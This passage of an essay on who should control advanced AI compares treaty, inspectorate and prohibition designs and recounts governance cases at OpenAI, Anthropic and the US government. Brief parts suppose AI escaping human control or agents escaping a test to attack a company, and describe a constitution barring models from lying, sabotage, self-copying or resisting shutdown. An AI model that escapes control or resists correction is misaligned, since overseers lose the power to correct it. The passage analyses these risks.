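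The treaty would also be temporary, and members would have to replace it within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This follows the precedent of Intelsat, where the United States gave up its majority. But the United States stood to lose only influence over telephone calls, whereas members of this treaty could be renegotiating after the majority owner had gained a far more powerful technology. The smaller founders would do better to settle the permanent terms before AGI is built, while the project still needs their chips.

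### CERN and a single world project

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the other common model for a joint project. Twelve states founded it in 1954. Each member has one vote on the council, though richer members pay more. CERN's convention forbids military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

A "CERN for AI" would have to drop CERN's equal voting and open publication. The United States would be unlikely to put up most of the money for a project in which it had one vote in 12, and publishing the design of a superintelligence would let anyone copy it. CERN is also slow. The Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, 14 years after CERN's council approved it. Bostrom doubts that such a laboratory could keep up with companies, or keep secrets with an international staff. He also points out that founding one would not stop others from developing superintelligence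 themselves.

The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from doing so. It would be highly secure, focus on safety and share the benefits among its members. It resembles CERN mainly in its joint ownership, and it would work only if the ban were effective.

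In *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, Bullock (2025) imagines a Global AGI Agency as the main controller of a single AGI, with support from the United Nations, the engineers' association IEEE, governments and companies. Bullock lists ten challenges, including the centralisation of power, resistance from companies and the limits of democratic accountability. The scenario also assumes that the world starts with only one AGI, and ensuring this may be harder than any of the agency's later work.

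### An inspectorate

Inspectors could oversee several projects without merging them. In 2023 OpenAI proposed an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that would cover only projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test their compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers could deploy them. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find the projects. Companies could start by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them.

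The companies would still give the orders and keep the profits, so an inspectorate would mainly settle who can halt the system. OpenAI also mentioned the possibility of a joint project set up by major governments, or an agreed limit on how much frontier AI could improve each year.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, has less power than the authority OpenAI described. Its inspectors measure nuclear material and compare the results with what a country has declared. They try to detect the loss of as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. If they find cheating, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, but it cannot close a reactor.

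Nuclear inspections have a mixed record. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and they discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and only nine have them now. Inspections deserve some of the credit, along with alliances and the cost of building a bomb.

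AI chips are a bit like plutonium in that few factories can make the best ones and inspectors can count them, but a thief can copy model weights without removing the original. The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers decide for themselves which of their sites to open. An AI inspectorate would be nearly useless under the same rules, because it would have to start with the most advanced work in the most powerful countries.

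### The plans of 1946

The IAEA was a second choice after the plan in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which a group of advisers including Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the US government in March 1946. They argued that inspection alone would fail because a country could legally run a reactor or enrichment plant for peaceful purposes and then use it to make bombs, so inspectors would have to guess its intentions. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any other dangerous plant would then be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a country that seized those on its own territory would not gain a decisive lead. Bostrom and Forethought would spread data centres among countries for a similar reason.

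Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to present the plan to the United Nations, added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted all countries to ban and destroy the bombs first, and refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, because it could not succeed without the Soviet Union.

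| Cause of failure | In 1946 | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives up the weapon first | The United States wanted controls first, the Soviet Union wanted disarmament first | Easier before anyone has a superintelligence, though the leaders would still have to give up their lead |
| The veto | The Soviet Union expected the other members to outvote it | Still applies. The United States and China both have a veto in the Security Council |
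| Inspectors as spies | Stalin did not want foreigners looking around Soviet industry | Worse in one way, because an inspector who sees the code may be able to steal it |
| The weaker side expects to catch up | Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb and tested one in 1949 | Still applies, since China is probably only months behind |
| Signs of bad faith | The United States tested a bomb in the Pacific 17 days after Baruch's speech | Likely to apply if developers keep training larger models during the talks |

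Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, so perhaps no version of the plan would have satisfied him, which makes the comparison discouraging. The main exception is the first row, which supports negotiating early. Governments might also be more willing to agree if they believed that nobody could control a superintelligence, whereas a government with an atomic bomb could control it.

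### A prohibition

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it could be done safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that invited every other country to join. People could keep using existing AI, but nobody could train a model with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. Training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would require monitoring.

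Countries would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and keep it where inspectors could check how its owners used it. On Aguirre's figures, 16 such chips perform about $1.6\times10^{16}$ operations a second, so an unregistered group would need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{1.6\times10^{16}}=6.25\times10^{7}\text{ seconds}\approx 2\text{ years}$$

of perfect, uninterrupted work to reach the limit. Someone could go faster by secretly linking many small groups, which is why the coalition would also track chips from the factory onwards.

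Better algorithms would make this limit obsolete, and Aguirre's too. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Monitors would look for such research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. If a country broke the rules, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. This resembles the deterrence Hendrycks and Khoja describe, except that the countries would have agreed beforehand on what justified an attack.

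The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows why verification matters. It banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people.

Enforcing a ban would also concentrate power. OpenAI argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but the worry is reasonable, because two governments would lead an organisation that could search data centres anywhere, forbid scientists to work on certain ideas, and authorise air strikes.

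The objection is much stronger against the research ban than against the limits on chips. Counting chips is no more threatening than counting plutonium, and chip inspectors could not run the world's economy or design new weapons, as the holder of a superintelligence might. Checking what researchers think about is closer to ordinary political surveillance, and governments could easily use it against people they dislike. The coalition might start with chips and keep the research rules narrow, though it would have to lower its chip limits more often as algorithms improved.

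MIRI's researchers admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They also leave for later the question of who would decide when superintelligence is safe and the ban can end, and who may then build it.

### Altman's three outcomes

In October 2026 Altman told OpenAI's employees that the race could end in three ways. The public accounts of his words are second-hand. The technology news site The Information reported the talk on 19 October, citing people familiar with it, according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*.

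In the first outcome, which Altman seemed to prefer, an international inspectorate like the IAEA would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the world's computing power. In the second, the leading laboratories would merge or work under a single CERN-like organisation that would supply models to the participating countries. Altman called this the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind.

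In the third, one company would get so far ahead through recursive self-improvement that it could cut off its rivals' access to chips, or "melt everyone else's GPUs". The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* quotes Altman as saying, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He also reportedly said that OpenAI could not risk losing ground to its competitors. If all the companies take that view, they could help bring about the outcome he called terrible.

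Altman called the third outcome the "Eliezer plan", after Yudkowsky. In 2022 Yudkowsky did use burning all the GPUs as an example of an act drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. But he now campaigns for an international ban, which Altman did not list. The inspectorate, which Altman seemed to prefer, would change OpenAI's position least, because the company would keep its models and profits.

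OpenAI plans to decide within a year which outcome to support, Infobae reports. It is also working with Google and Anthropic on a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the private body that oversees American stockbrokers and planned for launch in late 2026 or early 2027. The companies would remain separate, so the authority looks more like a small inspectorate than the smaller version of the merger that Infobae describes. Meta and Nvidia object that it would protect the three biggest laboratories from competition. According to Inc. Russia, the three had not yet agreed on some key issues.

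Altman complained that there were few proposals for a "speed limit" on AI development and almost none that would work. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find it hard to set a pace, let alone get every frontier developer to accept it.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common limit on AI development. Under the proposal, reported in the Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, developers would promise not to cross the limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a specific milestone. He did not say what the first limit should be. Altman endorsed the idea, which builds on the cap on yearly progress that OpenAI had suggested in 2023.

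The limit would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its typical probability (the geometric mean) is 1/4 and its perplexity is 4. A better model has a lower perplexity, so the limit would set a minimum perplexity. Pachocki acknowledges that the numbers are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. A company could therefore make its model more capable without breaching the limit by having it reason for longer. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

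By 1 December Altman and Greg Brockman had gone further, and OpenAI now proposes common standards that would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each threshold. The two argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it went far beyond what people can understand. They want society to set the limit, and expect it to rise as safety methods improve. But they do not yet say what governments would do or who would enforce the limit, including who could halt a company that ignored it.

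| Design | Who gives the orders | Who can halt the system | Who shares the gains | How people replace the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Global Investment | The company's managers, within the host government's rules | The host government, and perhaps a group of countries with keys | Shareholders around the world and the governments that tax them | Shareholders elect a new board, unless the founders have most of the votes |
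| National project | The head of government, through the project's director | The same leader, or a legislature that knows enough to cut the funding | That country, and anyone it chooses to share with | Elections, if they still work |
| Forethought's international project | The United States on ordinary matters, with other founders on major ones | Founders' leaders, through the kill switches | Investors and countries in good standing | A new treaty within five years of AGI, or by 2045 |
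| Multinational AGI Consortium | A body representing its member states | The same body | The member states | The members change its leadership, with no rival project to turn to |
| Inspectorate | Each developer | Inspectors, if governments back them | Developers, their investors and customers | Each company's own rules |
| Prohibition | Nobody, as long as it holds | The coalition, by stopping anyone from building one | Everyone keeps existing AI, and nobody gains from superintelligence | Governments would have to choose a holder before lifting the ban |
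| One dominant company | Whoever runs the company | Probably nobody outside it | Whoever the company chooses | Outsiders have no reliable way to do it |

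## How companies and governments have divided control so far

All the designs in the last section depend on people obeying whoever the rules put in charge. AI companies and governments have already tried a few such rules on ordinary AI. Several times, someone with formal authority gave an order without knowing whether anyone would obey it.

### One person in control of AGI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, partly because its founders feared that Google would end up controlling AGI. By 2017 they had concluded that they needed far more money than donors would give, and they discussed setting up a company. Elon Musk, the main donor, wanted to run it and own most of the shares. In an email that later became evidence in court, he wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He proposed choosing four of the first seven directors.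 The board would then grow to 12, or to 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world, reducing his share of the seats to a third or a quarter.

In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Elon Musk in an email that the proposed structure for OpenAI gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but they answered that it was still a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to. In the same email they asked Sam Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him. The talks collapsed, and Musk left OpenAI's board in early 2018.

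Sutskever and Brockman objected to what Musk could have done, not to what he intended, and Pettit objects to a kind monarch for the same reason. Musk could fairly have answered that the United States made a similar promise about Intelsat and kept it. But Intelsat's first agreement required its members to negotiate a permanent one, while Musk's co-founders would have had to rely on him, as majority shareholder, to reduce his own stake.

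Some of OpenAI's rivals have left control with their founders. Mark Zuckerberg owns a much smaller share of Meta than his votes suggest, but he has about 60% of the votes, so the other shareholders cannot remove him. He has warned against concentrating control of superintelligence in a few companies but has not offered to give up those votes.

### Five days in November 2023

In 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, created a company under its control that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. They had no comparable duty to the investors, and they alone would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote on the board.

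On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave few details. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Many of them were about to sell shares at a company valuation of $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if OpenAI fell apart. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

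Nobody had to break a rule to bring this about. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and a law firm's review later found that they had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct did not require his removal. The directors could have refused to give in. Helen Toner, one of the four, reportedly told colleagues that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. But if they had refused, Microsoft would probably have hired most of the same people to do the same work, without a nonprofit overseeing them.

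OpenAI's employees used the same power as the Berlin officials who helped stop Kapp's coup in 1920 by refusing to work for him. The officials were protecting the legal government, whereas the employees defeated the board that had legal authority over the company. Anyone who relies on staff to resist bad orders has to accept that they can also resist good ones, especially if they own shares. If AI systems did most of OpenAI's research, both a future board and a future chief executive would have less to fear from a walkout.

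The board might still have lost if it had planned better. A fuller explanation might have kept some employees on its side, and the directors could have consulted Microsoft beforehand. But the employees' savings would still have depended on a company that the board was supposed to be willing to shut down.

### What OpenAI's nonprofit kept

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there. The restructuring went through in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest.

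The Foundation can appoint and remove all the company's directors, so it has more power than a 26% shareholder normally would. Its safety and security committee can also block the release of a model, and on safety questions the company's directors must put the mission ahead of the shareholders. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the deal partly in exchange for conditions like these.

These are real legal powers, but nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also joined the company's board. The committee's veto matters most when managers want to release a model and the committee does not. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra tested the veto only if managers wanted to release it.

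Musk had meanwhile sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he had funded. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. Musk therefore could not use these claims to undo the restructuring, and the trial did not decide whether OpenAI had kept its founders' promises. Outsiders have few other ways to enforce those promises. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting its public purpose. The people it is supposed to benefit must rely on a state official to act for them.

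### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders, most of whom had left OpenAI, designed a different check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors. Its appointees made up more of the board over time and became a majority in April 2026, with four of seven seats.

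The trustees choose the people who can dismiss the chief executive, but they do not run the company or review each model. They would therefore face the same difficulty as OpenAI's old board if the staff and investors took his side. A board majority that has worked with investors' representatives for some time might still handle a crisis better than a few directors acting in secret over a weekend.

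A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's founders presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment failed. That is sensible, because the trustees choose their own successors, and otherwise nobody could replace them if they used their powers badly. But it also means the Trust can check the shareholders only as long as enough of them tolerate it.

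The share sale Anthropic is preparing would change who those shareholders are. If thousands of funds held the votes, they might struggle to assemble a supermajority against the Trust. They would also be less attached to it than early investors, who knew about it when they bought. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and the Trust did not prevent this. The trustees may have thought the change was right, so this is weak evidence of how strong the Trust is.

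### Whom the models obey

An AI company has to decide whose orders its models should follow, just as it decides who can give orders to its employees. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their answers.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source. The "root" rules in the Spec itself rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system messages come next, followed by the instructions of developers (the businesses that build products on the model) and then those of users. If an energy ministry builds an assistant and tells it to discuss only power cuts, the assistant will politely refuse a citizen who asks for a soup recipe, because the ministry's instructions outrank the citizen's. If the ministry told it to help read every citizen's private messages, the assistant should refuse the ministry too, because the root rules forbid helping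 with mass surveillance.

Those root rules also outrank OpenAI's own system messages, so the model should also refuse if an employee inserts an order to spy on a whole population. But OpenAI writes the rules and can change them before it trains the next model.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (OpenAI's "developers") and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order. But Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

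Anthropic lets Claude refuse to help but not actively resist. If someone steals the model, or a group inside the company bypasses its official procedures, Claude should stop helping and become passive. It still should not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere or fight shutdown or retraining. This is close to the system described earlier that refuses to help with a coup but still lets people correct it, and it shares that system's weakness. If a chief executive wanted Claude retrained to obey him, Claude would not resist, so the Trust, the board and the employees would have to stop him.

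Anthropic's choice seems right for now. A model that resisted retraining whenever it judged its makers illegitimate would be much more dangerous if its judgement were poor, and nobody can yet check that judgement reliably. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it. A government could therefore buy a system that follows rules other than the published ones. Both documents also describe the behaviour the companies are trying to train, and the incidents of 2026 showed that models do not always behave as intended.

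### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on classified networks, refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human involved. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, and to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that these threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Claude as essential and the second treated it as a danger.

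Anthropic refused, and Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, which Altman said included similar limits on surveillance and weapons.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and one version of the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other version while it considered the case. Neither interim ruling settled whether a supplier can attach such conditions to its technology.

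The Pentagon had a serious argument that a democratic government should not have to ask an unelected company's permission during a war. If Congress had banned the uses Anthropic objected to, the company would not have needed to. Anthropic answered that AI can be used in ways the law never anticipated, such as combining millions of legally purchased records into a profile of every citizen. This argument is also serious, and a company's refusal is one of the few checks available before a legislature updates the law.

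But the check is weak if another supplier is ready to step in. Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude for a particular use, but it could not stop the Pentagon from finding another model for it. The government could inflict heavy losses on the company, but it did not get the terms it demanded. Each had some control over what it owned, but neither could make the other cooperate. The two may have had more in common by autumn, when Amodei went to the White House to sign an agreement with Trump.

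### The Fable shutdown

The US government showed a more direct power in June 2026, when its restrictions led to the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described the shutdown as chaotic and concluded that Washington could "switch off the most powerful AI models overnight". Anthropic released two updated versions of Fable later that year.

A company stopped offering a leading commercial model because the state intervened, which is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to be able to halt a dangerous system. But the same government had tried to punish the same company four months earlier, which raises the worry that this power could be abused. A halt is easier to trust if a law states the grounds for it beforehand and the company can appeal to someone independent. Amodei asked for something like that in June, proposing a federal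 agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with statutory power to block unsafe models.

Trump issued a milder executive order in the same month that the US government helped take a model off the market. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine frontier models before release. According to the consulting firm EY, the order also directed the Treasury to coordinate a clearing house for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

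### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord covers existing systems. Trump also signed an executive order that day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Under the order, federal agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as far as the law allows.

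The Accord is one page long. The companies promise four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls, to monitor what models can do during training and deployment and to stop them from getting into other people's systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes them if they do not.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

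Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

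CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the first deadlines, which officials and the companies set on 3 December. By 31 December each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors should therefore be in place about a month before the minimum standards are due. Even after the meeting, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the Accord as "nonbinding".

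Each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government did not appoint a common one or specify a single testing method. This can go wrong, as it did in accounting. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but nobody yet does this for AI auditors.

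The promises may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company that deceives its customers, and it has often used privacy policies as evidence. A company that advertised an independent audit and never held one could face a similar case. If a company promised only that it would aim to hold a meeting, a breach would be much harder to prove.

### The Super Intelligence Force

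Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the government's AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, the senior Pentagon official Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that they answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

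The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That period ends on 12 February 2027. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, citing Politico's account of the charter, says that Wiles can extend the task force's work or move its functions to another agency. The task force will report on risks, including threats to civil liberties and possible harm from too much regulation.

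The Super Intelligence Force has already asked the companies for information. At its first meeting, it agreed to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the members did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. The charter only requires them to examine whether reporting should become a legal duty, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

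California already imposes such a duty. Its frontier AI law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The task force also absorbs an earlier team set up to challenge state AI laws in court. The federal government could therefore weaken existing binding state rules before it has any of its own.

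Kupor has gone further than the charter in describing what the government might do. He told CNBC that officials would not "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He described auditors reporting to company boards, while the government could still verify their findings and take companies to court under existing law. He opposed a general slowdown because other countries would carry on.

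Some Democrats in Congress object that a task force cannot replace enforceable safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. She has a point about durability, since a president who creates a body by announcement can abolish it the same way. But the Force includes people whose agencies have real powers, so it could act quickly if Trump wanted it to.

Its mandate also combines promotion with restraint, because Kupor describes its goal as continuing to win and doing so responsibly. The Atomic Energy Commission likewise promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until Congress decided in 1974 that one body should not do both and split the commission up.

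### A standards authority with no state behind it

In July, about a month after the Fable shutdown, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body for frontier AI, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. The AI companies would pay for it, the government would back it, and independent experts would hold a majority on its board. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass before it could be deployed in the United States. TechCentral reports that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the idea, while Amodei still preferred an agency with its own legal powers. Hassabis also wanted to include Chinese models, but did not explain how an American body would get their makers to submit them.

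OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By late September the plan no longer included a role for the federal government. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) relays a report that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. The authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said how it would enforce any of this.

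This removes the part of FINRA that makes it effective. Federal law requires almost every firm that deals with the public as a broker to belong to FINRA, which can fine its members and bar individuals from the industry. A broker who ignores FINRA loses the right to do business, whereas an AI company that ignored the new authority could leave and lose only some reputation. Certifying auditors might still be worthwhile, because companies would find it harder to hire a friendly one.

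Opponents of the present plan disagree about what is wrong with it. Bill Gates says that self-regulation is not enough, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has made a similar criticism. Meta and Nvidia object on competition grounds. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits because he distrusts a regulator that the White House controls. That distrust is reasonable after the dispute with Anthropic. A body created by Congress, whose members the president could not easily dismiss, would address both Gates's and Gadinis's objections better than the present plan, but it would require a new law.

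### Talks between the United States and China

Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The Chinese government called the dialogue the China-US AI Dialogue. The two countries had already agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement included no way to check compliance.

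A channel for incidents lets one government ask the other what is happening, but it does not let either inspect a laboratory or stop a training run. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline made it easier for either side to explain a missile launch, though it could not stop the missile. An AI channel could help in the same way if, for example, agents escaped from an American test and attacked a Chinese company, and Beijing had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate.

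| Arrangement | Who can inspect | Who can give orders or halt a system | Is the power binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Its safety committee | It can replace the company's directors, and the committee can block a release | Yes |
| Anthropic's Trust | The directors it elects | Those directors, if they vote together | Yes, unless a supermajority of shareholders changes it |
| June 2026 review scheme | The government, if the company agrees | The company | No |
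| White House Accord | An auditor the company chooses | The company | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nobody new, though it wants companies to report incidents | Nobody new, though its members' agencies keep their own powers | No new binding powers |
| Standards Authority (planned) | The authority, or auditors it certifies | The companies have not said | Undecided |
| US-China dialogue | Neither government | Neither government | No |

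### How much the cases can support

In the cases with a clear result, the side that prevailed had something the other side needed. OpenAI's employees could take their skills elsewhere, the attorneys general could oppose a restructuring that OpenAI badly wanted, and the US government could keep Anthropic's model off the market. The directors who dismissed Altman had only their legal authority. This suggests that an assessment of any future holder of control should consider both what its charter allows and what happens if the people or machines below it refuse to obey.

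But only one board has tried to dismiss the head of a leading AI company against the wishes of its staff, and it explained its decision badly, so another board might do better. All these cases are American, and most involve the same two companies. News coverage also skews the record, because a failed dismissal is widely reported, while a board committee that quietly talks managers out of a release is not.

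Most of the new arrangements have no results yet. The Accord's first deadline is the end of December 2026, the Force reports in February, and the Standards Authority does not exist. It would be good evidence that the Accord works if a company held back its most valuable model after an auditor criticised it, particularly if a competitor was about to release its own.
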